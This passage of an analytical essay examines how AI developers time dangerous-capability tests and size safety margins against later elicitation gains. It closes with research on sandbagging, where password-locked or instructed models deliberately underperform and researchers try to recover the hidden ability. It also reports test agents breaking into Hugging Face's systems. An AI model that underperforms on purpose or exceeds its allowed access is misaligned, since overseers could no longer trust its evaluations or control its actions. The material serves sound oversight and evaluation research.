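| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | The strongest attackers it expects, given how it releases the model | Day of the test | New or changed deployments; otherwise "as needed" | Advisory group judges, and may ask for more tests |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Not specified | Day of the test, with a safety margin | Decision every six months on updating the report, with exceptions | OpenAI has sometimes treated the model as over |
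| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Realistic attackers, possibly with stolen weights | Up to the next expected test | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of new methods | Model counts as over |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Not specified | Coverage date of the report | Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge |

Google DeepMind relies more on acting early. The thresholds in its current rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), are called Critical Capability Levels. The company says it aims to detect when models reach these levels throughout the model lifecycle, which would include the period after release. It also uses early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. If a new scaffold takes a model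 over the threshold while some safeguards are already running, the developer's delay in noticing does less damage.

### Between tests

Any verdict about what can be elicited now can become outdated. If a method that takes a model over the threshold is equally likely to appear on any day, then with a test every six months it will go unnoticed for three months on average and six at worst. Testing also takes time, and Anthropic's 2025 target was to finish within about a month. Anthropic's current Risk Reports can be up to 30 days out of date at publication. A method that appears the day after one report's coverage date may not feature in a report until almost seven months later.

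Testing more often can come at the expense of thorough tests and better methodology. Anthropic originally retested every three months, but it switched to six in 2024 after finding that the shorter interval led its teams to make this tradeoff.

A simple model shows why that might have been right. Let *d* be the chance that a single round of testing notices the problem, and assume that the rounds are independent. The wait until the next test averages w/2, and each missed detection adds another *w*, so the average delay before anyone notices is

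w/2 + w(1/d − 1) = w(1/d − 1/2).

A thorough test every six months that catches 90% of problems gives an average delay of 3.7 months. A rushed test every three months that catches half of them gives 4.5 months. The faster schedule does better only if each test still catches more than about 58%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which makes frequent testing look better than it is, because a team that misses a method once will often miss it again for the same reason.

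Retesting whenever someone publishes a promising method avoids most of the delay, but it doesn't help with methods that their inventors keep secret. A criminal group that finds a good scaffold has no reason to publish it, so the developer will learn of it only by inventing something similar or by catching the group using it.

Secret methods are a particular problem for Anthropic's 2025 definition of "widely accessible", which excluded anything that depends on confidential information. A state intelligence service may well have such methods. Anthropic's stronger security standard did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't help them much. But in that testing, Anthropic would have looked for the effects of widely accessible methods, not those a state might keep secret. The requirement to represent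 realistic attackers partly makes up for this, if testers can guess what such a state can do.

### Who decides what is surprising

Anthropic defined "widely accessible" but left "surprising" undefined. The natural reading is that an advance is surprising if it exceeds what Anthropic had forecast. On that reading, the less progress a developer forecasts, the more progress counts as surprising, and the easier it is for a model to pass. A model that scores 35% against a threshold of 50% passes if the developer expects new methods to add 10 points before the next test, but fails if the developer expects them to add 20. The verdict then depends on a forecast that Anthropic called informal, about effects that it said were very difficult to estimate.

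OpenAI's rules use similar words, including "expected" attackers, "reasonable grounds", and capabilities that have "materially" changed. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a rule that has to cover methods nobody has seen yet. Words like "reasonable" are common in law and mostly work there, but a judge with no stake in the case usually decides what they mean, whereas the company that wants to release the model interprets these rules itself.

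Developers could partly remedy this by writing down their forecasts before each round and publishing them with the results. A company that repeatedly forecast 5 points and got 15 would then struggle to call the next 15 surprising. Developers haven't made much use of this advantage of the time-indexed standard. Neither of Anthropic's policies explicitly required it to publish a record of how its forecasts turned out.

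Developers also have some control over when they have to test, because they choose when to release a model. Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly" more capable and so needs its own analysis. OpenAI can skip an update if it plans to release a better model within a month, even though that release may be delayed. Testing can be put off without bad faith, because a team busy with a launch will tend to interpret an ambiguous deadline in its own favor.

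A more basic problem is that release may be the wrong event to time verdicts by. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came before there was any release to approve. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. That framework let OpenAI apply its tests at a checkpoint during development, but only if its forecasts suggested that the model might pose a severe risk. A time-indexed standard can handle this by setting the first verdict much earlier, before the model gets access to tools in training, and by treating the model itself as the actor.

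Outside checks on the reporting schedule are limited. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its 2026 policy. This review would presumably catch a late report, but it covers procedure, not whether the conclusions were correct. External review of a Risk Report's substance is compulsory only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, requests it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

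### What outside reviewers make of the rules

Independent reviewers have criticized the same discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complains that the company generally doesn't say how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

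These complaints are about who decides and how firmly, and a developer could address many of them while keeping dated verdicts. It could, for example, combine an expiry date with the burden-of-proof rule that Anthropic had in 2025. If the old verdict expired before the developer could show that the model was still under the threshold, it would have to treat the model as over the threshold until it could. A slow or badly planned test would then work against the developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this, but under it a new assessment should only "ideally" be finished within one month, and the policy did not specify a model's status if that deadline passed.

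## Safety margins for improvements that come after testing

An expiry date is useful only if the verdict stays correct until that date. Developers can make this more likely with a safety margin. They test the model with current methods, but pass it only if it is far enough below the threshold that the improvements people are likely to find before the next test won't push it past the threshold. This is the usual compromise between the time-indexed and timeless standards.

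To choose the size of the margin, a developer has to estimate how much post-training enhancements add to a model's ability, and how quickly.

### Measuring improvements in computation

Test scores are a poor unit for this. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out that a 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a bigger gain in ability than 5% on another. They therefore convert every improvement into training computation. The **compute-equivalent gain** of an enhancement is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match its benefit. The calculation has four steps:

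1. Take a model whose developer used training computation C as efficiently as possible, and measure its score p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score p′.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model of the same family would need to score p′ without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 operations scores 40% on a test, or 52% with a new scaffold. If larger models in the same family reach 52% without the scaffold when trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the scaffold's gain is 5, meaning it raises the score as much as five times the training compute would.

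Step 3 is the hard one because there is rarely a sibling model of exactly the right size. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running experiments, and these results often gave only a minimum for the gain. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a small language model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests must be more than 20.

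Here are some of the enhancements in the survey. The one-time cost is the computation for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
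| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffold that assigns sub-tasks to copies of the model | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80× |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
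| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more people could improve a frontier model this way than could afford to train one. They suggested that developers might create a safety buffer by applying protective measures at capability levels somewhat below the dangerous ones.

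A developer can't take the size of that buffer directly from the table, though. The survey mostly compares enhanced models with plain ones. If testers already let the model reason step by step and use tools, their results include those gains, and the buffer only has to cover later improvements. The gains also tend to be narrower than those from more training, which helps with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic. A gain of 20 on one benchmark is therefore worth much less than 20 times the training. The survey probably also overrepresents successes, because researchers seldom publish enhancements that do nothing. Davidson and colleagues say they have high confidence only in the general picture, not in any single estimate.

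The survey also left open how much several enhancements achieve together, and it reports the size of each gain but not how long it took to find. A gain of 20 that took researchers three years to find calls for a very different safety margin from one that took three months.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published an experiment that comes closer to what a developer needs to know. It compared the gains from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with the gains from METR's own later attempts to improve the model's performance.

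The test consisted of 195 fairly easy tasks, including repairing a faulty server, finding facts on the web and solving beginners' hacking exercises. METR first tested GPT-4 without any post-training, in a simple scaffold that let it run commands. It then tested two versions that OpenAI had released, from March and June 2023, in the same scaffold. Finally, it kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps. In the last step, the model proposed eight actions at every turn, and a copy of it fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

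| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw GPT-4, simple scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 version, simple scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 version, METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a model has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent, it isn't easy to make it dramatically more capable.

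If that's right, the margin should depend on how finished the model is when the developer tests it. A model in the middle of training needs a large margin because the developer's own post-training is still to come, while a finished model may need a much smaller one.

METR's scaffolds roughly follow its progress over the previous year, so the last two rows compare older and newer methods on the same weights. A margin should rest on this kind of measurement, but there are several reasons not to rely on this one. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only in the limited way OpenAI's service allowed, and it left out some obvious techniques. The tasks weren't dangerous ones, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement on abilities it had no commercial reason to develop. The Project Naptime result with GPT-4 Turbo also shows that a new scaffold can still improve a finished model enormously on a particular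 task. On the other hand, METR partly chose tasks on which a similar agent had already had some success, which may exaggerate the differences between agents.

The METR experiment and the survey by Davidson and colleagues concern models from 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence about the method than about the right margin for a model released in 2026. To estimate that margin, a developer today would have to repeat the experiment by freezing the weights of a current model and retesting it every few months with whatever methods have appeared since.

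### How long a verdict lasts

Suppose a developer did have a good estimate of the speed. Let C be the model's effective compute when tested, C* the effective compute at which a model of the same kind would reach the threshold, and G the factor by which new enhancements multiply effective compute in a year. Then a verdict of "under" holds for w months if

C × G^(w/12) < C*.

Solving for w gives

w < 12 × log(C*/C) / log G.

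The safety margin is the ratio C*/C. If G is 4 (an invented figure), new enhancements double the model's effective compute in six months, so a margin of 2× lasts six months. The table shows how long the margin lasts, in months, for other values.

| Safety margin | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 4 | G = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 2× | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 6× | 31.0 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 9.3 |

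To use the formula, a developer has to convert test scores into effective compute. The hypothetical hosted model scored 35% at release against a threshold of 50%. If models of this kind gain 10 points each time their training computation doubles, the 15-point gap equals one and a half doublings. With G at 4, enhancements add the equivalent of two doublings a year, so the below-threshold verdict should hold for just under nine months.

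C* is usually a guess too, because the developer estimates the threshold before it has built a model that crosses it. If G is 4, a developer that overestimates C* by a factor of two will trust its verdict for six months too long, however large the margin.

METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do, rather than by effective compute. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before. The sum of the success rates on all the levels, L, gives a "horizon" of 4^L minutes. A model that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and nothing after that has an L of 3.34, or a horizon of about 1.7 hours. The tester then adjusts the horizon for further training or for some number of months of better elicitation, and compares the result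 with the threshold.

A horizon is easier to picture than effective compute. METR designed it so that equal steps would represent roughly equal increases in ability, but acknowledged that it had not yet checked this by experiment. It was also unwilling to recommend a full set of thresholds and gave only one "very conservative" bound: a model with a horizon of less than an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

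### Anthropic's 6× buffer

Anthropic (2023) put numbers on its margin in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It made two separate allowances for elicitation.

Anthropic set one such margin as a budget. It counted a model as over the threshold if the model was already dangerous, or if post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its training cost would make it so. Testers had to consider the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. Judging by the cost of computation alone, most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have fitted within this budget, though fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text would have exceeded it, at about 10% of training cost.

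Anthropic also built in a buffer by aiming to design its tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It committed to testing again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The three-month schedule was necessary because Anthropic tracked effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts text, which a better scaffold doesn't change.

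Anthropic mainly wanted the buffer so that it could keep training a model safely while the tests were running, but new enhancements use up the same buffer. Suppose a model only just passes, with a margin of 6×, and Anthropic goes on training it until just short of the fourfold increase that would require a new test. The remaining margin is 6 / 4 = 1.5×. If G is 4, new enhancements use that up in about 3.5 months. The three-monthly test comes due about two weeks before then, and has to be run in that time.

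In this worst case, the margin has to cover both the extra training and the enhancements, so it must be larger than 4 × G^(w/12). The table lists the required margin for two values of G.

| Time between tests | G = 3 | G = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| Six months | 6.9× | 8.0× |

A 6× buffer is therefore large enough with tests every three months but too small with tests every six months. This buffer is enough for three-month testing if G is below about 5, and for six-month testing only if G is below 2.25.

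The column for G = 3 uses Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training enhancements multiply the best models' effective compute by 3 each year. The estimate comes from a footnote quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version of the policy. Anthropic put total growth at roughly 35× a year and attributed the rest of it to more computation (4.2×) and better algorithms (2.8×). The commentary suggests that 3× may be too high.

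### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

In October 2024 Anthropic removed both the 6× buffer and the 1% budget, and moved from testing every three months to every six so that its teams could test more thoroughly. It removed the numbers partly because specific methods go out of date. In the current policy's change log, Anthropic adds that the science of evaluations is not yet mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be, although this is "still an aspirational goal". It replaced the numbers with the requirements on realistic attackers and informal forecasts that were still in the 2025 policy.

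Anthropic's 2025 policy still made some allowance for the future. The company said it included "headroom" in case someone stole a model in the months after testing, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, and used it to create a model over the threshold. It didn't say how much.

Anthropic had a fair reason for dropping the buffer. The 2023 policy's only explanation for 6× was that it was larger than the 4× between tests, and nobody had measured G well enough to do better. But a number based on weak evidence can still be useful, because outsiders can check it against the developer's other claims. Anyone with the 2023 policy and the 3× estimate can work out that a six-month interval requires a margin of almost 7× in the worst case. After October 2024, Anthropic no longer published a margin to compare with that figure.

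The new six-month interval was also loosely worded. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and to run a full assessment if they had. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected to the word "routinely" and called for a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already said this. The author answered that checks at five and a half months and then at seven and a half could satisfy the rule as written. The author agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but thought it should say so clearly. If G is 4, enhancements would produce about 2.4× growth over seven and a half months, compared with 2× over six.

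Another commenter on the same post said the old deadline had its own problem, because tests had to be finished within three months of the last round and it is hard to predict how long testing will take. The commenter presumed this was why Anthropic missed the deadline by three days in its latest round.

### Forecasting later gains

Several people have tried to estimate G because the margin depends so heavily on it. Eli and Joel, who worked with SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, tried to turn the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time. They produced some very rough rates, but mainly concluded that the existing data was insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and for direct measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities.

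Developers can also forecast directly whether a model will cross a line, without estimating G. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, its teams estimated how likely the model was to cross their early-warning lines after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put the chance at roughly 30% for the ability to act and replicate autonomously, 30% for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. Anthropic had deliberately set these lines below the real thresholds.

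A forecast in this form is easy to understand and, unlike a single value of G, differs by type of danger. But a 30% chance of crossing an early-warning line doesn't show how far the model is below the real threshold, so the forecast can't replace the margin. It also covers only what Anthropic's teams would find. Anthropic had said that its methods were probably far from optimal, and that it could be substantially underestimating what outsiders could elicit.

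### Where a margin can fail

The formula assumes that enhancements improve everything at the same steady rate. In the survey, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth a factor of thousands on some tasks and nothing on others. If a single G is averaged over many tasks, the margin will be too small for whichever dangerous ability improves fastest. A developer could use a separate G for each capability threshold, but would then have to measure each one on tasks close to the danger in question.

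Improvements also come in jumps, so a margin can fail even when the developer has estimated G correctly. Suppose G is 4, but the whole gain arrives once a year, on an unpredictable day. A developer with a six-month window would choose a margin of 2×. That margin fails in the half of windows that include the jump, because the model's effective compute rises by 4×, and it is unnecessary in the rest.

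If the window were shortened to three months, only a quarter of windows would contain a jump, but a 2× margin would still fail in every one of those. However short the window, a margin has to be larger than the jump to cover it. A cautious developer should therefore calculate one margin for steady growth over the window and another for the largest single improvement it considers plausible, then use the larger. A developer that considers a jump as large as the Naptime scaffold's plausible would need a very large margin.

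G may also differ between weak and strong models. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning typically helps bigger models more, and that many enhancements work only in sufficiently large models. A value of G measured on older models could therefore be too low for newer ones. It could also be too high if developers now build the most useful enhancements into their models before testing them.

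Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Declare and Justify*. A buffer only works if warning signs appear well before the danger does. They argue that no method can predict how much additional computation separates the warning signs from the dangerous ability, or whether there is a gap at all. Both might appear together if they depend on the same underlying skill. Forecasters could earn some trust with a track record, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that few generations of models may remain before dangerous ones arrive.

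They would still let developers use tests and forecasts, but they want regulators to make developers publish the underlying assumptions, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. Regulators would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. For a safety margin, the assumptions would include G, C* and the size of the largest plausible jump. Under this proposal, Anthropic, which left out the size of its buffer because it was unsure what the right size was, would have had to defend a number or stop development.

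### How testing affects the length of the warning

A safety margin gives a developer some warning only if testing detects when an AI model has entered it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a simple mathematical model of how long detection takes.

They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale y, from harmless to catastrophic. The most capable AI system at time t has a true level y_t, which rises over time. Developers don't know y_t. They only know the highest level at which one of their tests has caught the system doing something dangerous. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level, and tests for levels above y_t never find anything. The chance that the tests have so far missed the crossing of a threshold y* is then

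exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

Just after a system crosses the threshold, the integral is close to zero and the tests will almost certainly miss the crossing. The chance of catching it grows as the system moves further past the threshold, because more tests become able to detect something. So in this model developers always find out late, unless they add a safety margin by setting their alarm below the level they are worried about.

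Bova and colleagues use illustrative numbers to model AI systems that gain one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. With sensitive tests, the developer detects the crossing after half a step on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, it takes one and a half steps on average and misses the crossing a little under 10% of the time. If both sets of tests become much weaker above level 6, because nobody has built good tests for more dangerous abilities, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40% for the less sensitive tests and from almost nothing to about 10% for the more sensitive ones. A developer therefore needs good tests on both sides of the threshold. If it only builds tests for levels below the threshold, it will have little chance of noticing when a model crosses it.

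Bova and colleagues vary how sensitive the tests are, but not how often developers run them. It isn't hard to add this. Suppose the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the scale has no upper end, and AI systems gain one level per year. If developers tested constantly, they would detect a crossing after 1/k years on average. If they test at fixed intervals, they also have to wait for the next test, which takes half an interval on average. The average delay is therefore

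1/k + (interval / 2).

Setting k to 2 and 0.5 reproduces the delays in the first example by Bova and colleagues. The table below uses these values for a developer that sets its alarm one level (one year's progress) below the threshold. The warning time is what remains of that year after the delay.

| Tests | Interval | Average delay | Average warning before the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
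| Sensitive (k = 2) | Six months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Sensitive (k = 2) | Three months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Weak (k = 0.5) | Six months | 27 months | None (15 months late) |
| Weak (k = 0.5) | Three months | 25.5 months | None (13.5 months late) |

Testing twice as often gains a month and a half in each case, while using the better tests gains a year and a half. If a developer already runs sensitive tests every six months, switching to every three months is worthwhile only if the tests lose less than 20% of their sensitivity. This supports Anthropic's decision to test less often and more thoroughly, at least if its teams used the extra time as intended.

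The earlier calculation, with rushed and thorough tests, favored frequent testing more than the model by Bova and colleagues does, because it assumed that every round had a new chance of finding the problem. In their model, repeating the same tests on an unchanged system reveals nothing new. Real testing probably falls between the two, since a team that repeats its tests will usually have learned a few new techniques.

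Bova and colleagues doubt that developers will keep their tests sensitive. In their simulation of companies competing to release first, spending on new tests falls as the systems become more capable. The early tests work well for a while, then become inadequate just as the systems pass the threshold. They also argue that, until something clearly goes wrong, testing after release is unlikely to change estimates of danger quickly, because teams have to prepare for the next model. A developer that expects this of itself should set a larger margin at release, since the retest meant to correct the verdict may be late or superficial.

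## Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or adds one

A developer that sets a safety margin counts later gains in elicitation against the model. This is easy to justify for a new prompt or scaffold, which doesn't change the model's parameters, but harder for fine-tuning. A high score after fine-tuning should count in the model's assessment if the training drew out something the model could already do. But if the training taught the model something new, the tester may have made a harmless model dangerous, and the score depends as much on the tester's data as on the original model.

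A clear way to tell whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or added it would be useful, especially because a developer whose model shows a dangerous capability after fine-tuning has an obvious reason to claim that the fine-tuning added it.

### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin think the common definition of a capability, reliable success under some conditions, is incomplete because a model can succeed reliably by accident. In their example, Kevin, an expert on Ming vases, might have memorised the answer for every vase in the test. Or he might be sorting the vases by wear, and be right only because the forgeries happen to be more worn. BERT, an early language model, similarly scored well on tests of logical inference by relying largely on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples where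 those rules failed.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They use "trying" as shorthand for cases where aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, without claiming that models have intentions.

A tester can check whether a model is trying to add by changing one of the numbers in a sum and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model is trying, it should also give the same answer when the tester rewords "what is 23 + 34?" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The tester discards the outputs that fail this check and scores the rest. If few outputs are left, the result is weak evidence.

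This account explains refusals well. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it try less often, but usually doesn't change how often it succeeds when it does try, so the model keeps the ability. The account works less well for a model whose refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get it to try. The model might still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do the task. (Philosophers have long discussed similar human cases, such as a person who could pick up a spider if she tried, but whose phobia stops her from trying.) As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model have some real probability of producing an output that leads to success.

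Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, so its success doesn't settle what the original could do. On their account, the original has the ability only if it would also succeed under some conditions without fine-tuning. This is hard to apply, because success may depend on a prompt that nobody has found. Carro and colleagues ask testers to state whether they tested an original model or a fine-tuned variant, which at least makes it clear which model a score belongs to.

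Harding and Sharadin are mostly interested in general abilities, which aren't tied to a particular time. "Jian can hit a home run" describes a general ability, unlike "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch." But they also allow for deployment-specific abilities, which are tested by holding fixed whatever users can't change. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write malware but lacks the deployment-specific one. A time-indexed verdict is closer to a deployment-specific claim, and it would be out of date if someone stole the weights without the filter.

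### Whether enough data makes any model pass

In a forum discussion about testing for dangerous capabilities, one participant asked whether there is any test that a model wouldn't pass after fine-tuning on enough relevant data. They predicted, for example, that fine-tuning on a billion tokens (short pieces of text) from virology papers would greatly raise a model's score on a test of virology knowledge. They thought this might happen even if the papers had been in the original training data, because the model would have seen them most recently.

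Another participant replied that whether to include fine-tuning depends on what the test is for. If the model will stay behind an interface that doesn't offer fine-tuning, the tester can leave it out. If someone might steal the weights, or the developer plans to publish them, the tester should include it, because attackers would train the model on the task they cared about.

The reply is right about attackers, but it doesn't fully answer the original worry. The same billion tokens would improve many other models, including ones that attackers can already download, so a high score after fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the danger comes from this model.

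The case where the model had already seen the papers is a problem for the distinction between revealing a capability and adding one. The facts had some effect on the model's parameters, but it couldn't recall them reliably until it saw them again. Similarly, if a student rereads old lecture notes the night before an exam, there may be no correct answer about whether the notes revealed her knowledge or added to it.

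### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers need a model whose abilities they already know to test whether a proposed dividing line works. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

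Deciding whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or added one requires a definition of what the model could do beforehand. Under one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. A capability is hidden *from* someone if there is a prompt that brings it out and that person doesn't know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from a developer but not from an attacker.

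Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. When explaining mistakes in code, the models improved quickly but never performed as well as they did with the password.

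The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and doesn't require anyone to write examples. It recovered most of the performance on the two coding tasks. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers to learn from.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could work in that study, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering failed, a method that changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt) but not its parameters.

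Le and colleagues made a version of steering work. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, found the directions in which the two sets differed, and set the activations along a few of these directions to their honest values. Earlier attempts had only pushed the activations in a chosen direction, which often isn't enough because performance in these models jumps only when the value gets close to the honest one.

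In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text. They identified the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when a model underperformed, then trained small adjustments to those heads on a few correct answers. On one model, this worked better with four examples than ordinary fine-tuning did with sixteen.

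In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team had to work out which ones they were.

| Experiment | Models | Data used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Locked models of about 7 billion parameters | One example for most long-answer tasks, a few hundred for MMLU | Most of the hidden performance |
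| Taylor and colleagues | Underperforming versions of Llama-3.3-70B | One correct example of the test task | Full performance in every case |
| Le and colleagues | Eleven locked models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | About 40 pairs of honest and underperforming runs | 94–101% of the lost performance |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | Four models told to underperform, 20 to 70 billion parameters | A small set of correct answers | 64–77% on MMLU, up from 17–47% |
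| Niyigaba and colleagues | Two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* | A small set of correct answers | About 52% accuracy |

Le and colleagues obtained their steering result on school science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on these, recovering 90–103% of the lost performance. (A figure above 100% means the model slightly beat its own score with the password.) For two of the models, two to five pairs were enough. Steering also recovered at least 92% of the lost performance on three models specialised in code, but only 39% on a general-purpose model.

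In experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 18–39% accuracy on the two locked Mistral models, well below their own method. But putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% on one model and 51% on the other, so the new method wasn't needed. Fine-tuning was also erratic, in one case averaging 28% with a spread of about 17 points over five runs. A tester who fine-tuned that model once and got a low score could easily have concluded that it lacked the ability.

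### Possible dividing lines

The simplest proposal is to count the fine-tuning examples a model needs to show an ability, and to treat the ability as already present if it needs only a few. The locked models all had the ability beforehand, and most recovered it from very little data, but they don't show whether a new ability would need more. Recovering MMLU performance, however, took hundreds of examples, so a cutoff of ten would have wrongly classified that ability as new.

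Examples also differ in how much information they contain. The correct letter in a four-way multiple-choice question carries at most two bits, so the answers to 512 questions come to at most 128 bytes, too little to contain much general knowledge. But a single long example might describe the one laboratory technique the model was missing. A better rule would limit how much relevant information the examples contain, though there is no standard way to measure that.

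Harding and Sharadin suggest comparing the computation used in fine-tuning with that used in the original training. This comparison can mislead when fine-tuning adds knowledge, as in the virology example. Fine-tuning takes roughly as much computation per token as the original training, so for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, fine-tuning on a billion more would take about 0.01% as much computation. That tiny share would suggest that fine-tuning added almost nothing, even if the papers appeared after the original training ended and the model can't have learned their results from it. Because adding facts takes little computation, a low share is much better evidence that the model already had a skill than that it already had the knowledge.

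A tester can also check whether the gains spread to tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 examples from a single subject or difficulty level, and usually recovered about as much performance on the others as when the examples covered all of them. This held for mathematics and, less evenly, for MMLU. Training on code also helped unlock mathematics, and vice versa. Le and colleagues used a few recordings of a model answering school science questions to steer it on questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks. This recovered about 90% of the hidden performance, which the school science questions can't have taught the model.

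Transfer like this is the best evidence that a small amount of training has revealed an existing capability. A lack of transfer is much less informative. Taylor and colleagues found that training models on tasks where the models weren't underperforming didn't restore performance on tasks where they were, even though the models already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar result. Transfer is also weaker evidence after a lot of training, because extensive training on mathematics might teach general habits of careful reasoning that help with chemistry.

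Testers can also look at what the model could do before fine-tuning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about reinforcement learning, treats a task as effectively impossible for a model that fails all 128 attempts. Such a model's true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, because a model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

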